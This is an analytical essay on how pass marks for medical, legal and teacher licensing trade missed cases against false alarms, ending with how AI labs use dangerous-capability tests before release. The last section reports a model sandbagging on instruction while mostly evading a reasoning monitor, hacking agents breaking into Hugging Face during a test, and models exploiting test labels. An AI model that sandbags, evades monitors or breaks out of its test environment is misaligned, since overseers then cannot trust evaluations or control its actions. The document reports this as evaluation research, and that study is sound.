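The most efficient limit Tiffin and colleagues tested was three attempts at the written part, with no limit on the practical part. It would have excluded 14 of the 176, along with 666 others, or about 48 others for each of the 14. They recommended this stricter limit on the written part.

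They also considered admitting only doctors who passed both parts at the first attempt, and suggested that this might roughly halve the rate of sanctions and warnings. The rule would have excluded 79 of the 176 doctors who were sanctioned or warned, but also 9,479 of the others, which is 45% of each group. The number of cases would have fallen by almost half, but so would the number of doctors, leaving the rate unchanged. This may be partly because the extra risk was clearest among doctors who had failed several times, whereas a first-attempt rule mostly excludes people who failed once.

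### Weighing the two mistakes

Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, distinguish two ways to improve a yes-or-no decision, which are to make the test more accurate and to choose a better threshold, so that the cases found are worth the false alarms. CREATE (2022), discussing algorithms that select airline passengers for extra screening, notes that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any score, however accurate, so somebody has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

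A simple rule connects the threshold to the costs. Suppose that admitting a doctor who later receives a sanction (a missed case) costs *R* times as much as refusing a doctor who would not have received one (a false alarm). For a candidate with risk *p*, the expected cost of admission is *p* × *R*, and the expected cost of refusal is 1 − *p*. Refusal is better when:

*p* × *R* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (*R* + 1)

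*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

The rule also works in reverse, so any pass mark implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In the main example, the pass mark is 1.645 SDs below the others' mean. At that score, the bell curve for the sanctioned group is 2.4 times as high as the curve for the others. Multiplying 2.4 by the base odds of 1,300 to 98,700 gives odds of 0.032, or a 3.1% risk of sanction. A board that chose this mark to prevent sanctions would be treating a missed case as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm.

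The table shows the best pass mark for other cost ratios.

| Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Refuse candidates with a risk above | Others rejected | Sanctioned group caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 17% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 53% | 77% |

The best pass mark depends heavily on the ratio. Exam scores are a weak predictor, so most candidates' estimated risks lie close together, and a small change in the threshold affects many of them. Doubling the ratio from 50 to 100 raises the share of harmless candidates refused from a sixth to more than half. Nobody knows the true ratio to within a factor of two, partly because sanctions range from a warning to the loss of a license, and many have nothing to do with patient care.

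Each refusal also does more harm as refusals become more common, because patients may go without a doctor. If other candidates fill the empty posts, some of them will later be sanctioned too. In the main example, replacing everyone below the pass mark with typical successful candidates would bring in about 59 doctors who are later sanctioned, so the net reduction would be about 159 instead of 217.

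Concern about the supply of doctors has affected the debate over PLAB. MDDUS's *Raise pass marks for overseas graduates* reports that researchers in 2014 judged the standard "set too low" because doctors who passed did worse than British graduates in later specialist exams. They acknowledged that a higher mark would affect medical workforce planning. The GMC's working group responded that PLAB tests whether a doctor is ready for a junior post and is not meant to predict success in specialist exams.

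### When a weak predictor is worth using

A board can also weigh the benefit of a pass mark against the harm from wrong refusals. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* calls the difference the net benefit, which here equals the number of cases caught minus the number of wrong refusals divided by *R*. If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal (*R* = 50), the net benefit in the main example is 217 − 4,935/50, or about 118, equivalent to catching 118 cases with no wrong refusals. If it is only 10 times as bad, the net benefit is 217 − 4,935/10, or about −277, and the board would do better to admit everyone.

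A weak test can also be useless when the stakes are very high. In the main example, one doctor who passes is later sanctioned for every 87 who pass and are not. If a missed case were more than 87 times as bad as a false alarm, even the candidates who passed would be too risky to admit. This pass mark is therefore better than admitting everyone or refusing everyone only when a missed case is between about 23 and 87 times as bad as a false alarm.

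The same reasoning applies to much rarer and more serious events. Suppose an event happens in one case in 100,000 and the test for it is as weak as the exams, with a gap of 0.68 SD. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless cases would produce about 30,000 false alarms for each true case it caught. That could still be worthwhile if the event might kill many people and a false alarm meant only a short delay, such as extra screening for an airline passenger or further checks on an AI model before release. The test would be worth using at this threshold if a missed case were between about 30,000 and 114,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, it would be better to ignore the test and take the precaution every time. A test that caught 80% of true cases with the same false-alarm rate would be useful over a much wider range, from about 6,250 to 475,000 times as bad.

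Calculating these figures requires estimates of how common the event is and how differently the dangerous cases score. Wakeford and colleagues could measure both because hundreds of doctors in their data had received sanctions, but we can only guess at them for an event that has never happened.

A weak predictor is more useful when the response to a low score does less harm. Suppose that a board admitted low scorers but supervised them closely for a year, that this did a tenth as much harm as refusing them, and that it prevented half of their sanctions. In the main example, supervision would be worthwhile if a missed case did more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, whereas keeping low scorers out would require a ratio of more than 23.

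A board could also give low scorers a second, different test. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* recommends repeated testing for early type 1 diabetes, because a single test for a rare condition can produce more false alarms than true cases. Doctors can wait for confirmation when treatment is not urgent or has serious side effects, but they may have to act on the first positive result when a disease is severe and highly contagious.

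## What happened when exams were waived or changed

A pass mark protects the public only if the people it keeps out would have done more harm than the people who work in their place. Studies of scores cannot test this, because everyone in them had to take the exam. The best evidence comes from places that dropped or introduced an exam. Nearly all of it concerns lawyers and teachers. In both professions, people who entered without the exam did about as well as others at first, but differences appeared later.

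### The missing experiment in medicine

While planning the MLA, the GMC commissioned a review of the evidence on licensing exams, *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016). The reviewers searched for work published between 2005 and April 2015 and found 73 relevant papers. Only 24 contained evidence on the exams' validity, and the rest mostly offered opinions.

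The 24 studies included the North American ones linking exam scores to patient deaths and complaints. But none compared patients' outcomes before and after a country introduced an exam, and no country had introduced one in a way that allowed comparison with a control group. Archer and colleagues conclude that better doctors do better on licensing exams, but that nobody has shown that introducing an exam improves doctors or makes patients safer.

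The General Medical Council (GMC) acknowledged in its summary, *A review on the impact of licensing examinations for doctors*, that claims about patient safety rest on correlations, but it went ahead with the Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA) anyway. The MLA's single national start date makes it much harder to compare graduates who took the exam with those who did not. Researchers could have made that comparison if the exam had started at a few medical schools and spread to others over several years.

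### Lawyers who never took the bar exam

American lawyers normally have to pass a bar exam, and each state sets its own pass mark. Some states used to let graduates of local law schools skip the exam, an arrangement called the diploma privilege. Four states abolished it in the 1980s.

Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, compared graduates of the four law schools affected who got their licenses before and after the change. Sanctions might have become more or less common over those years for other reasons, so Rozema also tracked lawyers in nearby states whose rules stayed the same. The estimate is then:

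effect of the exam = change in the four states − change in the nearby states

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that sanction rates in both groups of states would have moved in parallel if no state had changed its rules.

TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021) reprints the main results. Within ten years of getting a license, 1.7% of the lawyers who had skipped the exam had received a public sanction, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of those who had passed it. A gap appeared only later, with the exam requirement reducing the share of lawyers with a sanction from 5.1% to 3.9% over 25 years.

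The delay may arise partly because lawyers are rarely sanctioned early in their careers. In California, they face almost no public discipline in their first ten years, so a study that covered only those years could easily miss a real effect.

Other rule changes may explain part of the reduction. Each of the four states made at least one at about the same time, such as adding an exam on legal ethics or changing how it treated applicants with felony convictions, so Rozema could measure only the combined effect. Rozema also had no individual records for the unsanctioned graduates of the four schools, and had to estimate how many got licenses after the change. An error in that estimate would make the later sanction rate too high or too low, although Rozema's checks suggest that it made little difference.

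ABA Journal's *How could alternative licensure alter lawyer labor supply?* reports Rozema's later estimate that abolishing the bar exam would increase the supply of lawyers by 16%. If that figure applied to the four states, an exam would have excluded about 138 of every 1,000 lawyers licensed without one, leaving 862. At the 25-year rates, 51 of the 1,000 would be sanctioned, compared with 34 of the 862. By this rough calculation, the exam would have prevented 17 sanctions by excluding 138 lawyers, or about eight lawyers for each sanction.

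The 138 missing lawyers would then have had a 12% risk of a sanction, about three times the risk for those who passed. That is possible but high for a weak predictor, so the other new rules probably account for part of the reduction. Studying for the exam may also have improved the lawyers who passed.

### Bar scores in California and Nevada

Two other studies have influenced the debate over the bar exam, although both test only whether scores correlate with later performance. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) examined California's plans to lower its pass mark, which was then 1440 out of 2000. They collected public disciplinary records for 240,707 lawyers and modeled discipline among those who graduated between 1975 and 2006.

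Anderson and Muller did not have the lawyers' exam scores. They estimated them from the typical admission-test scores at each lawyer's law school, so everyone from the same school got the same estimate. The model gave these risks of public discipline over a 35-year career:

| Estimated bar exam score | What the score represents | Risk of discipline |
|---|---|---|
| 1552.5 | Average for those who passed first time | 3.7% |
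| 1440 | California's pass mark | 8.8% |
| 1350 | A proposed lower mark | 16.8% |
| 1330 | New York's pass mark | 19% |

The risks at the bottom of the table are the least certain. Nearly all the accredited law schools had estimated averages above 1440, so the model had little data on low scores. Anderson and Muller say the risk at 1330 would be closer to 15% if the relationship were a straight line, but that it could also be higher than 19%.

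Anderson and Muller also compared lawyers admitted in December with those admitted in June, which did not require estimated scores. Most of the December group had passed on their first attempt, while more than half of the June group had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group and 9.1% of the June group had been publicly disciplined. Since each group included both first-time passers and people who had failed before, Anderson and Muller estimated separate rates of about 3.8% for those who passed the first time and over 12% for those who had failed at least once.

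Patton (2017), a retired law professor, objected in *144 is not the answer* that the research did not show that low scores cause misconduct, and so could not justify California's pass mark. Anderson and Muller agree that they have not shown causation. Lawyers from less prestigious schools more often work alone and handle clients' money, and sole practitioners accounted for 78% of the disciplinary cases that California completed in one year. But Anderson and Muller argue that their forecast does not depend on the cause, because if low scorers face more discipline for any reason, admitting more of them will lead to more discipline.

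This argument fails if the extra risk comes from the job rather than from the new lawyers and the number of such jobs stays the same, because a lower pass mark would then mainly change who holds those jobs. Retakes also weaken the forecast. Anderson and Muller calculate that a pass mark of 1330 would let about 86% of first-time candidates from accredited schools pass, compared with 62% in July 2016, but they note that most people who fail eventually pass, so many of the additional lawyers would have entered the profession anyway.

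California's State Bar compared pass marks across states and found no relationship with lawyer discipline. Anderson and Muller reject that comparison because states investigate and punish lawyers so differently. This is a good objection and one reason to prefer Rozema's method, which compares each state with its own past.

In Nevada, researchers asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate new lawyers from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. The study covered 524 of the 1,414 lawyers who took the state's bar exam between 2014 and early 2020 and were admitted. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on their first attempt at the exam got ratings about 2% higher from supervisors and 4% higher from judges, with no difference in ratings from peers.

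The researchers concluded that the exam has little relationship with effectiveness, and UC Law SF (2025) reports that Nevada's Supreme Court used the findings to overhaul its licensing system. But the percentages make the relationship look weaker than it is. The researchers divided each difference by the full five points of the scale, but nearly all ratings fell between 3 and 5. A 4% difference is therefore 0.2 points, or a tenth of the range raters used. Before adjustment for other factors, exam scores explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of up to about 0.35. That would be respectable for a hiring test, since Sackett's team estimated the correlation for ability tests at 0.31.

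The lawyers also nominated their own raters, and presumably chose people who thought well of them. This could hide differences in quality. About half of those who had failed on their first attempt got average or better ratings, which suggests that a single failure is weak evidence of an individual lawyer's quality. The study could not include anyone who never passed.

### Teachers hired without the usual tests

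American states license teachers too, and most require at least one test of basic skills or subject knowledge. Goldhaber (2007), in *Everyone's Doing It, But What Does Teacher Testing Tell Us*, matched North Carolina teachers to their students and found that teachers with higher scores on some licensing tests tended to have students with larger achievement gains. But the tests often misclassified teachers. Some teachers whose students learned little had passed, and Goldhaber warns that states face a significant trade-off when they set a pass mark.

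*The Pandemic Learning Project* (Beach, King and Rotherham, 2025) cites a review in which 11 of 15 studies found that teachers who did better on licensing tests later did better at work. The evidence on doctors is about as consistent. In 2020 the pandemic closed the test centers, and most states let new teachers start without meeting the usual requirements. Perhaps 100,000 teachers started this way, which let researchers see what happens when a state suspends a test that predicts performance.

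| State | Minimum requirement | Length of license | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 50 hours of training | One year | Students gained as much as those of other new teachers, or more |
| Michigan | Most of a traditional training course | One year | Similar evaluations, but fewer top ratings |
| Massachusetts, first group | A bachelor's degree | Renewable for up to five years | Similar gains in test scores |
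| Massachusetts, later groups | A bachelor's degree | Renewable for up to five years | Lower scores in math and science |

New Jersey provides the most direct evidence about the tests because its emergency teachers had to take them within a year. Beach and colleagues report that these teachers passed less often than traditionally licensed teachers, yet their students learned just as much. The tests would have kept out people in this group who were doing the job adequately.

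The result is less certain than it looks, because the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups. It covered fewer than 230 emergency teachers. The Learning Policy Institute points out that it could measure gains only for students in grades 6 to 8, by comparing their 2022 scores with their 2019 scores. Each gain therefore reflected the work of a student's teachers over up to three years, and the researchers called their estimates imprecise.

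*Teacher Licensure and Workforce Quality* (2024), by Chi, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, examined emergency teachers hired in Massachusetts for the 2021–22 school year. Evaluators rated 82% of them proficient, and their students' scores grew about as much as those of other teachers' students. But FutureEd notes that emergency teachers who were new to the state's public schools received lower ratings and their students made less progress, particularly in English.

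Massachusetts kept issuing emergency licenses, and the results got worse. NCTQ's *Good Intentions, Worrisome Results* describes a later study by Backes, Cowan, Goldhaber and Theobald that included teachers who entered up to 2023. Students of emergency teachers scored lower in math and science than other students at the same school in the same year. Their reading scores did not differ. For the later groups of emergency teachers, the shortfall in elementary math was about as large as the difference between a first-year teacher and one in their fifth or sixth year. Emergency teachers were also five percentage points less likely to earn a good evaluation.

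The likely reason is that different people applied. Of the earliest emergency teachers, 60% had already passed their first licensing tests and a quarter had enrolled in a training program. Later emergency teachers were only about half as likely to have taken such steps. Most of the first group had chosen teaching before the rules changed, so the old requirements had already influenced who was in the group and how they had prepared. Goldhaber, who worked on both the New Jersey study and the later Massachusetts one, told Education Week (2025) that the early equality might not last if states made the changes permanent.

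None of these studies isolates the effect of the test, because the states also waived some training. The poor results in Massachusetts could come from teachers who had never practiced in a classroom. Missing training could also explain poor results in Texas, where many teachers now have no license and no obligation to get one. Beach and colleagues cite research showing that students of uncertified teachers there lost one to six months of learning, depending on the subject and grade.

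The waivers also had benefits. *Who becomes a teacher when entry requirements are reduced?* found that the Massachusetts emergency license let in people who had wanted to teach but could not meet the usual requirements. Between 11% and 14% of emergency teachers in the state were Black, compared with 3% of those with standard licenses. Beach and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic students do better with a teacher of their own race. Many emergency teachers also took jobs at schools that struggle to hire, where posts might otherwise have gone unfilled.

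### Why removing an exam may change little

Suppose 10,000 people want to enter a profession and 500 of them would fail its exam. If 4% of those 500 would later receive a sanction, compared with 1% of the others, the exam is a good predictor by the standards of the medical studies. The 9,500 who pass would receive 95 sanctions. Waiving the exam would add another 20, raising the overall rate from 1% to only 1.15%. Researchers would need more than 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

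The change would be even smaller if the exam duplicated other checks. If training schools and employers would have turned away 400 of the 500 anyway, only 100 would enter when the exam ended. They would add four sanctions, and the rate would rise to 1.03%. Scores would still predict sanctions, but the exam would prevent very few of them. Rozema suggests studying how much the bar exam overlaps with law school admissions and grades, character checks and malpractice insurance.

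Many people who fail an exam pass it on a later attempt, and others may be able to avoid it. Archer and colleagues describe how a foreign doctor could have avoided a British exam by first becoming a citizen of another European country, because European law exempted that country's doctors.

Supervision can limit the harm that weak entrants do. New doctors spend years in supervised training, where a senior colleague may catch a dangerous prescription. Similar support may have helped New Jersey's emergency teachers. According to Tennessee Firefly, one possible explanation for their good results is that they worked in schools with a record of strong student progress, which may have had support for new teachers. An exam might matter more in schools without such support.

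### Benefits that scores do not reveal

An exam can also prevent more harm than a comparison of scores would show, because studying for it can lower the risk of people who pass. Suppose studying cuts everyone's later risk by a fifth, whatever their score. In the example above, the 9,500 people who pass have 95 sanctions. Without the exam, they would have had about 119. Studying would therefore prevent about 24 sanctions, more than the 20 that the exam prevents by keeping people out. Comparing scores with later sanctions could not detect this benefit, because everyone in the comparison had studied.

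Exams may also discourage weak candidates from applying or trying again. Beach and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of prospective teachers who failed their first attempt gave up. Some would probably have taught badly, but others may have stopped because they could not afford another fee.

Schools respond to exams as well. Anderson and Muller argue that California's high pass mark discourages law schools from admitting large classes of weak students and encourages them to dismiss those who are failing. With a lower mark, schools might admit weaker applicants until as many failed as before. Archer and colleagues cite a survey of medical educators conducted after the USMLE added a test of clinical skills. More than a third of those who replied said their school had changed the aims, content or emphasis of its curriculum, but it is unknown whether their graduates then treated patients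 better.

### How close these studies come to a causal answer

Rozema's study comes closest to measuring the effect of requiring an exam. The states changed the rule for whole law schools, so the comparison does not depend on which lawyers chose to take an exam. The earlier graduates also knew they could skip it, so the results include any effect on studying as well as the effect of keeping people out. The main weakness is that other rules changed at the same time.

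The pandemic waivers are the next best evidence. States adopted them because test centers had closed, a reason unrelated to changes in teacher quality. But individual teachers still chose whether to use an emergency license, and the pandemic disrupted schools in many other ways. The later Massachusetts study partly addresses these problems by comparing students in the same school and year. The research on bar scores in California and Nevada is much weaker causal evidence because it compares people who all faced the same requirement.

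The studies indicate that these requirements probably do some good, but not how much of the benefit comes from the exams. They also suggest that the effects of a short waiver are a poor guide to what would happen if the exam were permanently abolished. The first people exempted have usually trained and studied as if they would have to take the exam. Later entrants know they won't have to pass it, so they may prepare less, or they may be a different group of people.

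States are now making lasting changes that could provide better evidence. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to earn a law license through a portfolio. Candidates who choose a portfolio may differ from those who take the bar exam, so comparing the two groups would not be enough. If more people applied than the program could take, the state could admit some by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away. Judging by Rozema's evidence, it would have to follow them for well over ten years.

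## How dangerous-capability tests decide an AI release

A company delays or restricts a model that scores high on a dangerous-capability test, so the worst mistake is to clear a model whose dangerous abilities the testers failed to bring out. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company weigh the test results together with other evidence rather than deciding on any single score.

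### From a threat to a score

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The safety report published with it, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes how the company started with a harm it feared and reached a decision.

The process starts with a threat scenario. In biology, the main one is a novice who tries to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI wrote three detailed versions, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and kept the details private because they might help an attacker. It hypothesizes that a lack of practical laboratory skill would stop such a novice, especially a lack of the unwritten know-how that scientists pick up by fixing failed experiments.

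Testers can't safely have a model help make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need a similar skill. OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work. For one set, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, introduced a realistic mistake into each and described the failed result. The model had to find and correct the mistake.

The next step is elicitation, in which OpenAI tried various prompts and software tools to draw out Astra's full ability. Refusals complicate this step because OpenAI trains its models to decline many biology questions, and a refusal gets no marks even when the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

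| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The result of the test on unwritten lab knowledge depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had declined or only partly answered, which put it above the threshold. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. An earlier version of Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test.

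OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative". Three of them are roughly the score that one expert in five would beat, and the 80% threshold for unwritten lab knowledge is based on the experts' most common answers. The groups of experts were small. Only 12 took the test on unpublished methods, so its threshold depends on the score of about the third-best expert.

Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat it as having "High" ability in biology, which it described as a precaution. Two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and studies of people doing real laboratory work might still change the conclusion. An exam body doesn't have this discretion and must fail a candidate who misses the pass mark by one point.

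### What happened when the score was high

Astra's hacking results had more effect on its release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could create new ways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

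The Critical level for hacking has a written description but no pass mark. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra did much better than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

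OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory without hints, and it broke into both. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was below the Critical level, but it chose the more cautious reading.

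The decision took about four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That was enough for OpenAI to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks, mainly because agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company released Astra two days later.

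OpenAI still released Astra, but the high score made the release depend on a second set of tests, which measured the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to trick it into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms also looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a flaw, while the version for approved security workers completed 92%. The safety of the release therefore depends partly on what the model refuses and partly on whether OpenAI approves the right people, which no test of the model can measure.

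### Three company frameworks

OpenAI uses test scores to help decide whether to classify a model as High or Critical, and its own rules require safeguards for any model it puts in either category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not describe the tests in detail, so OpenAI can replace them without amending it. The company dropped several for Astra, including both of the tests it had used to assess High hacking ability, because newer models solve nearly everything in them. Replacing an easy test is sensible, but it also means that OpenAI chooses the tests used to judge its own models.

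Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties decisions even less closely to test scores. The July 2026 version describes four thresholds in words. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months arguing that the risks are acceptable, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on sabotage on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities. Test results are used as evidence for such claims, but no result automatically triggers a decision.

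The policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped, careless ones would set the pace. This argument has some force, but a medical board could use the same reasoning to license a weak candidate because another state would have accepted them anyway.

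Decisions about Anthropic's research threshold can depend on forecasts rather than test scores. A company can meet the threshold by observing that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress or by expecting that it will. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. The independent evaluator METR had already examined Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

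At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company wanted its safety and security measures to keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process of early-warning tests, then a broader analysis of the model's abilities, and finally an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. The same criticism applies to the other two companies, although Anthropic requires outside review in some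 cases.

### A gate that stops high scorers

When a dangerous model scores below its true ability on a pre-release test, the company wrongly clears it and may have no reason to test it again, so the error harms the public. The same error on a medical licensing exam harms the candidate, a safe doctor who is wrongly denied a license but can usually retake the exam.

Exam bodies limit retakes so that weak candidates do not eventually pass by luck, but testers checking an AI model for dangerous capabilities should allow many attempts. A model that can carry out an attack one time in five will usually fail a single trial, but an attacker can run it many times. OpenAI allows repeated attempts in some of its tests. On ExploitBench, for example, it gives the model five attempts at each flaw and combines the results.

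The GMC raises PLAB's pass mark to allow for luck, but an equally cautious AI company would lower its threshold for dangerous capabilities. On one of the tests for the Critical level in biology, Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, close enough that the size of a safety margin could matter.

Memorized answers do less damage in a dangerous-capability test than in a licensing exam, where a student who has seen the questions may get a license without the knowledge. Higher scores on a dangerous-capability test lead to tighter restrictions, so a model trained on the questions ends up more restricted than it needs to be. This inconveniences the company but rarely endangers the public.

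A company that hopes to release a model has little reason to keep searching for dangerous abilities after a low score, and a thorough search takes time and computing power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that twelve companies' policies covered accountability, but only seven covered elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) and eight covered the conditions for halting development.

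A calculation with invented numbers shows how much elicitation matters. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous ability, and the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the testers would miss the ability in 30% of the models that have it, a low score reduces the chance to about 3%. If they make little effort to elicit the ability and would miss it in 80%, a low score reduces the chance only to about 9%. Both tests could use the same questions and threshold, and their published scores might look equally reassuring.

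Passing such a test therefore means only that particular testers, with particular tools and limited time, did not get the model to show the ability. OpenAI accepts this and describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

### What a low score assumes

Astra's release also relied on low scores. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In one self-improvement test, Astra solved 78% of 41 problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still under the threshold. A company has to make three assumptions to conclude from such results that a model is safe.

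One assumption is that nobody could cause the harm without the ability being tested. OpenAI chose some of its biology tasks with this in mind. In one task, the model must predict how small changes affect a well-studied protein, given the results for about half of them. Designing something new is much harder, so a model that fails this task is unlikely to manage it.

The assumption is weaker when a person could reach the same end by another route. OpenAI held a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts that helped it identify five obstacles an expert attacker might need help with: coming up with ideas, designing something new, laboratory work, practical operations and laboratory automation. All four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level concern design, so low scores on them show little about whether Astra could help with ideas or operations. SecureBio's tests covered some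 other skills, including reproducing biological AI models from published papers.

These thresholds also depend on opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that setting them was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The procedure resembles the Angoff panels that set exam pass marks, but Angoff panelists can draw on long experience of weak candidates, while nobody has experience of a model that has helped someone create a new pathogen.

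A company also has to assume that its testers drew out the model's full ability. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores leapt once it had better tools, which shows how wrong that assumption can be. Astra's attack on the browser is a newer example. Astra used up to 64 helper agents and took 29 hours to succeed, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours.

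Some evidence suggests that refusals did not hide much ability at the Critical level in biology. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with no training to refuse, and it scored about the same as the ordinary version. On the protein task, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, both below the threshold of 0.60.

A low score can also come from a faulty test. On an older task, picking out proteins that bind to a target, Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Astra is the stronger model, so its lower score probably doesn't reflect less knowledge. OpenAI has since retired the task, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had exactly one right answer.

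A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

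Finally, a low score is reassuring only if later tools will not add much to the model's ability. This assumption is the hardest to defend because those tools do not exist when the test takes place. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to its safety report about always-on agents that run on the model. These agents let the model work in ways that the original tests may not have covered. Outside developers also build tools, and they do not report to anyone before using them.

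Repeated testing can reduce this risk if the company keeps the model on its own servers, because it can add safeguards or withdraw access when a new tool makes the model more dangerous. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back, so that kind of release needs a much larger margin below the threshold.

### Government gates

No U.S. federal law requires an AI model to pass a test before release, but the government has kept models off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

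The official system is the White House's voluntary framework for hacking tests. Doctors know the pass mark before they take a licensing exam, but the framework's text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell what result would lead the government to object.

On September 29, six companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describe the commitments as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the commitments include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies police themselves for now.

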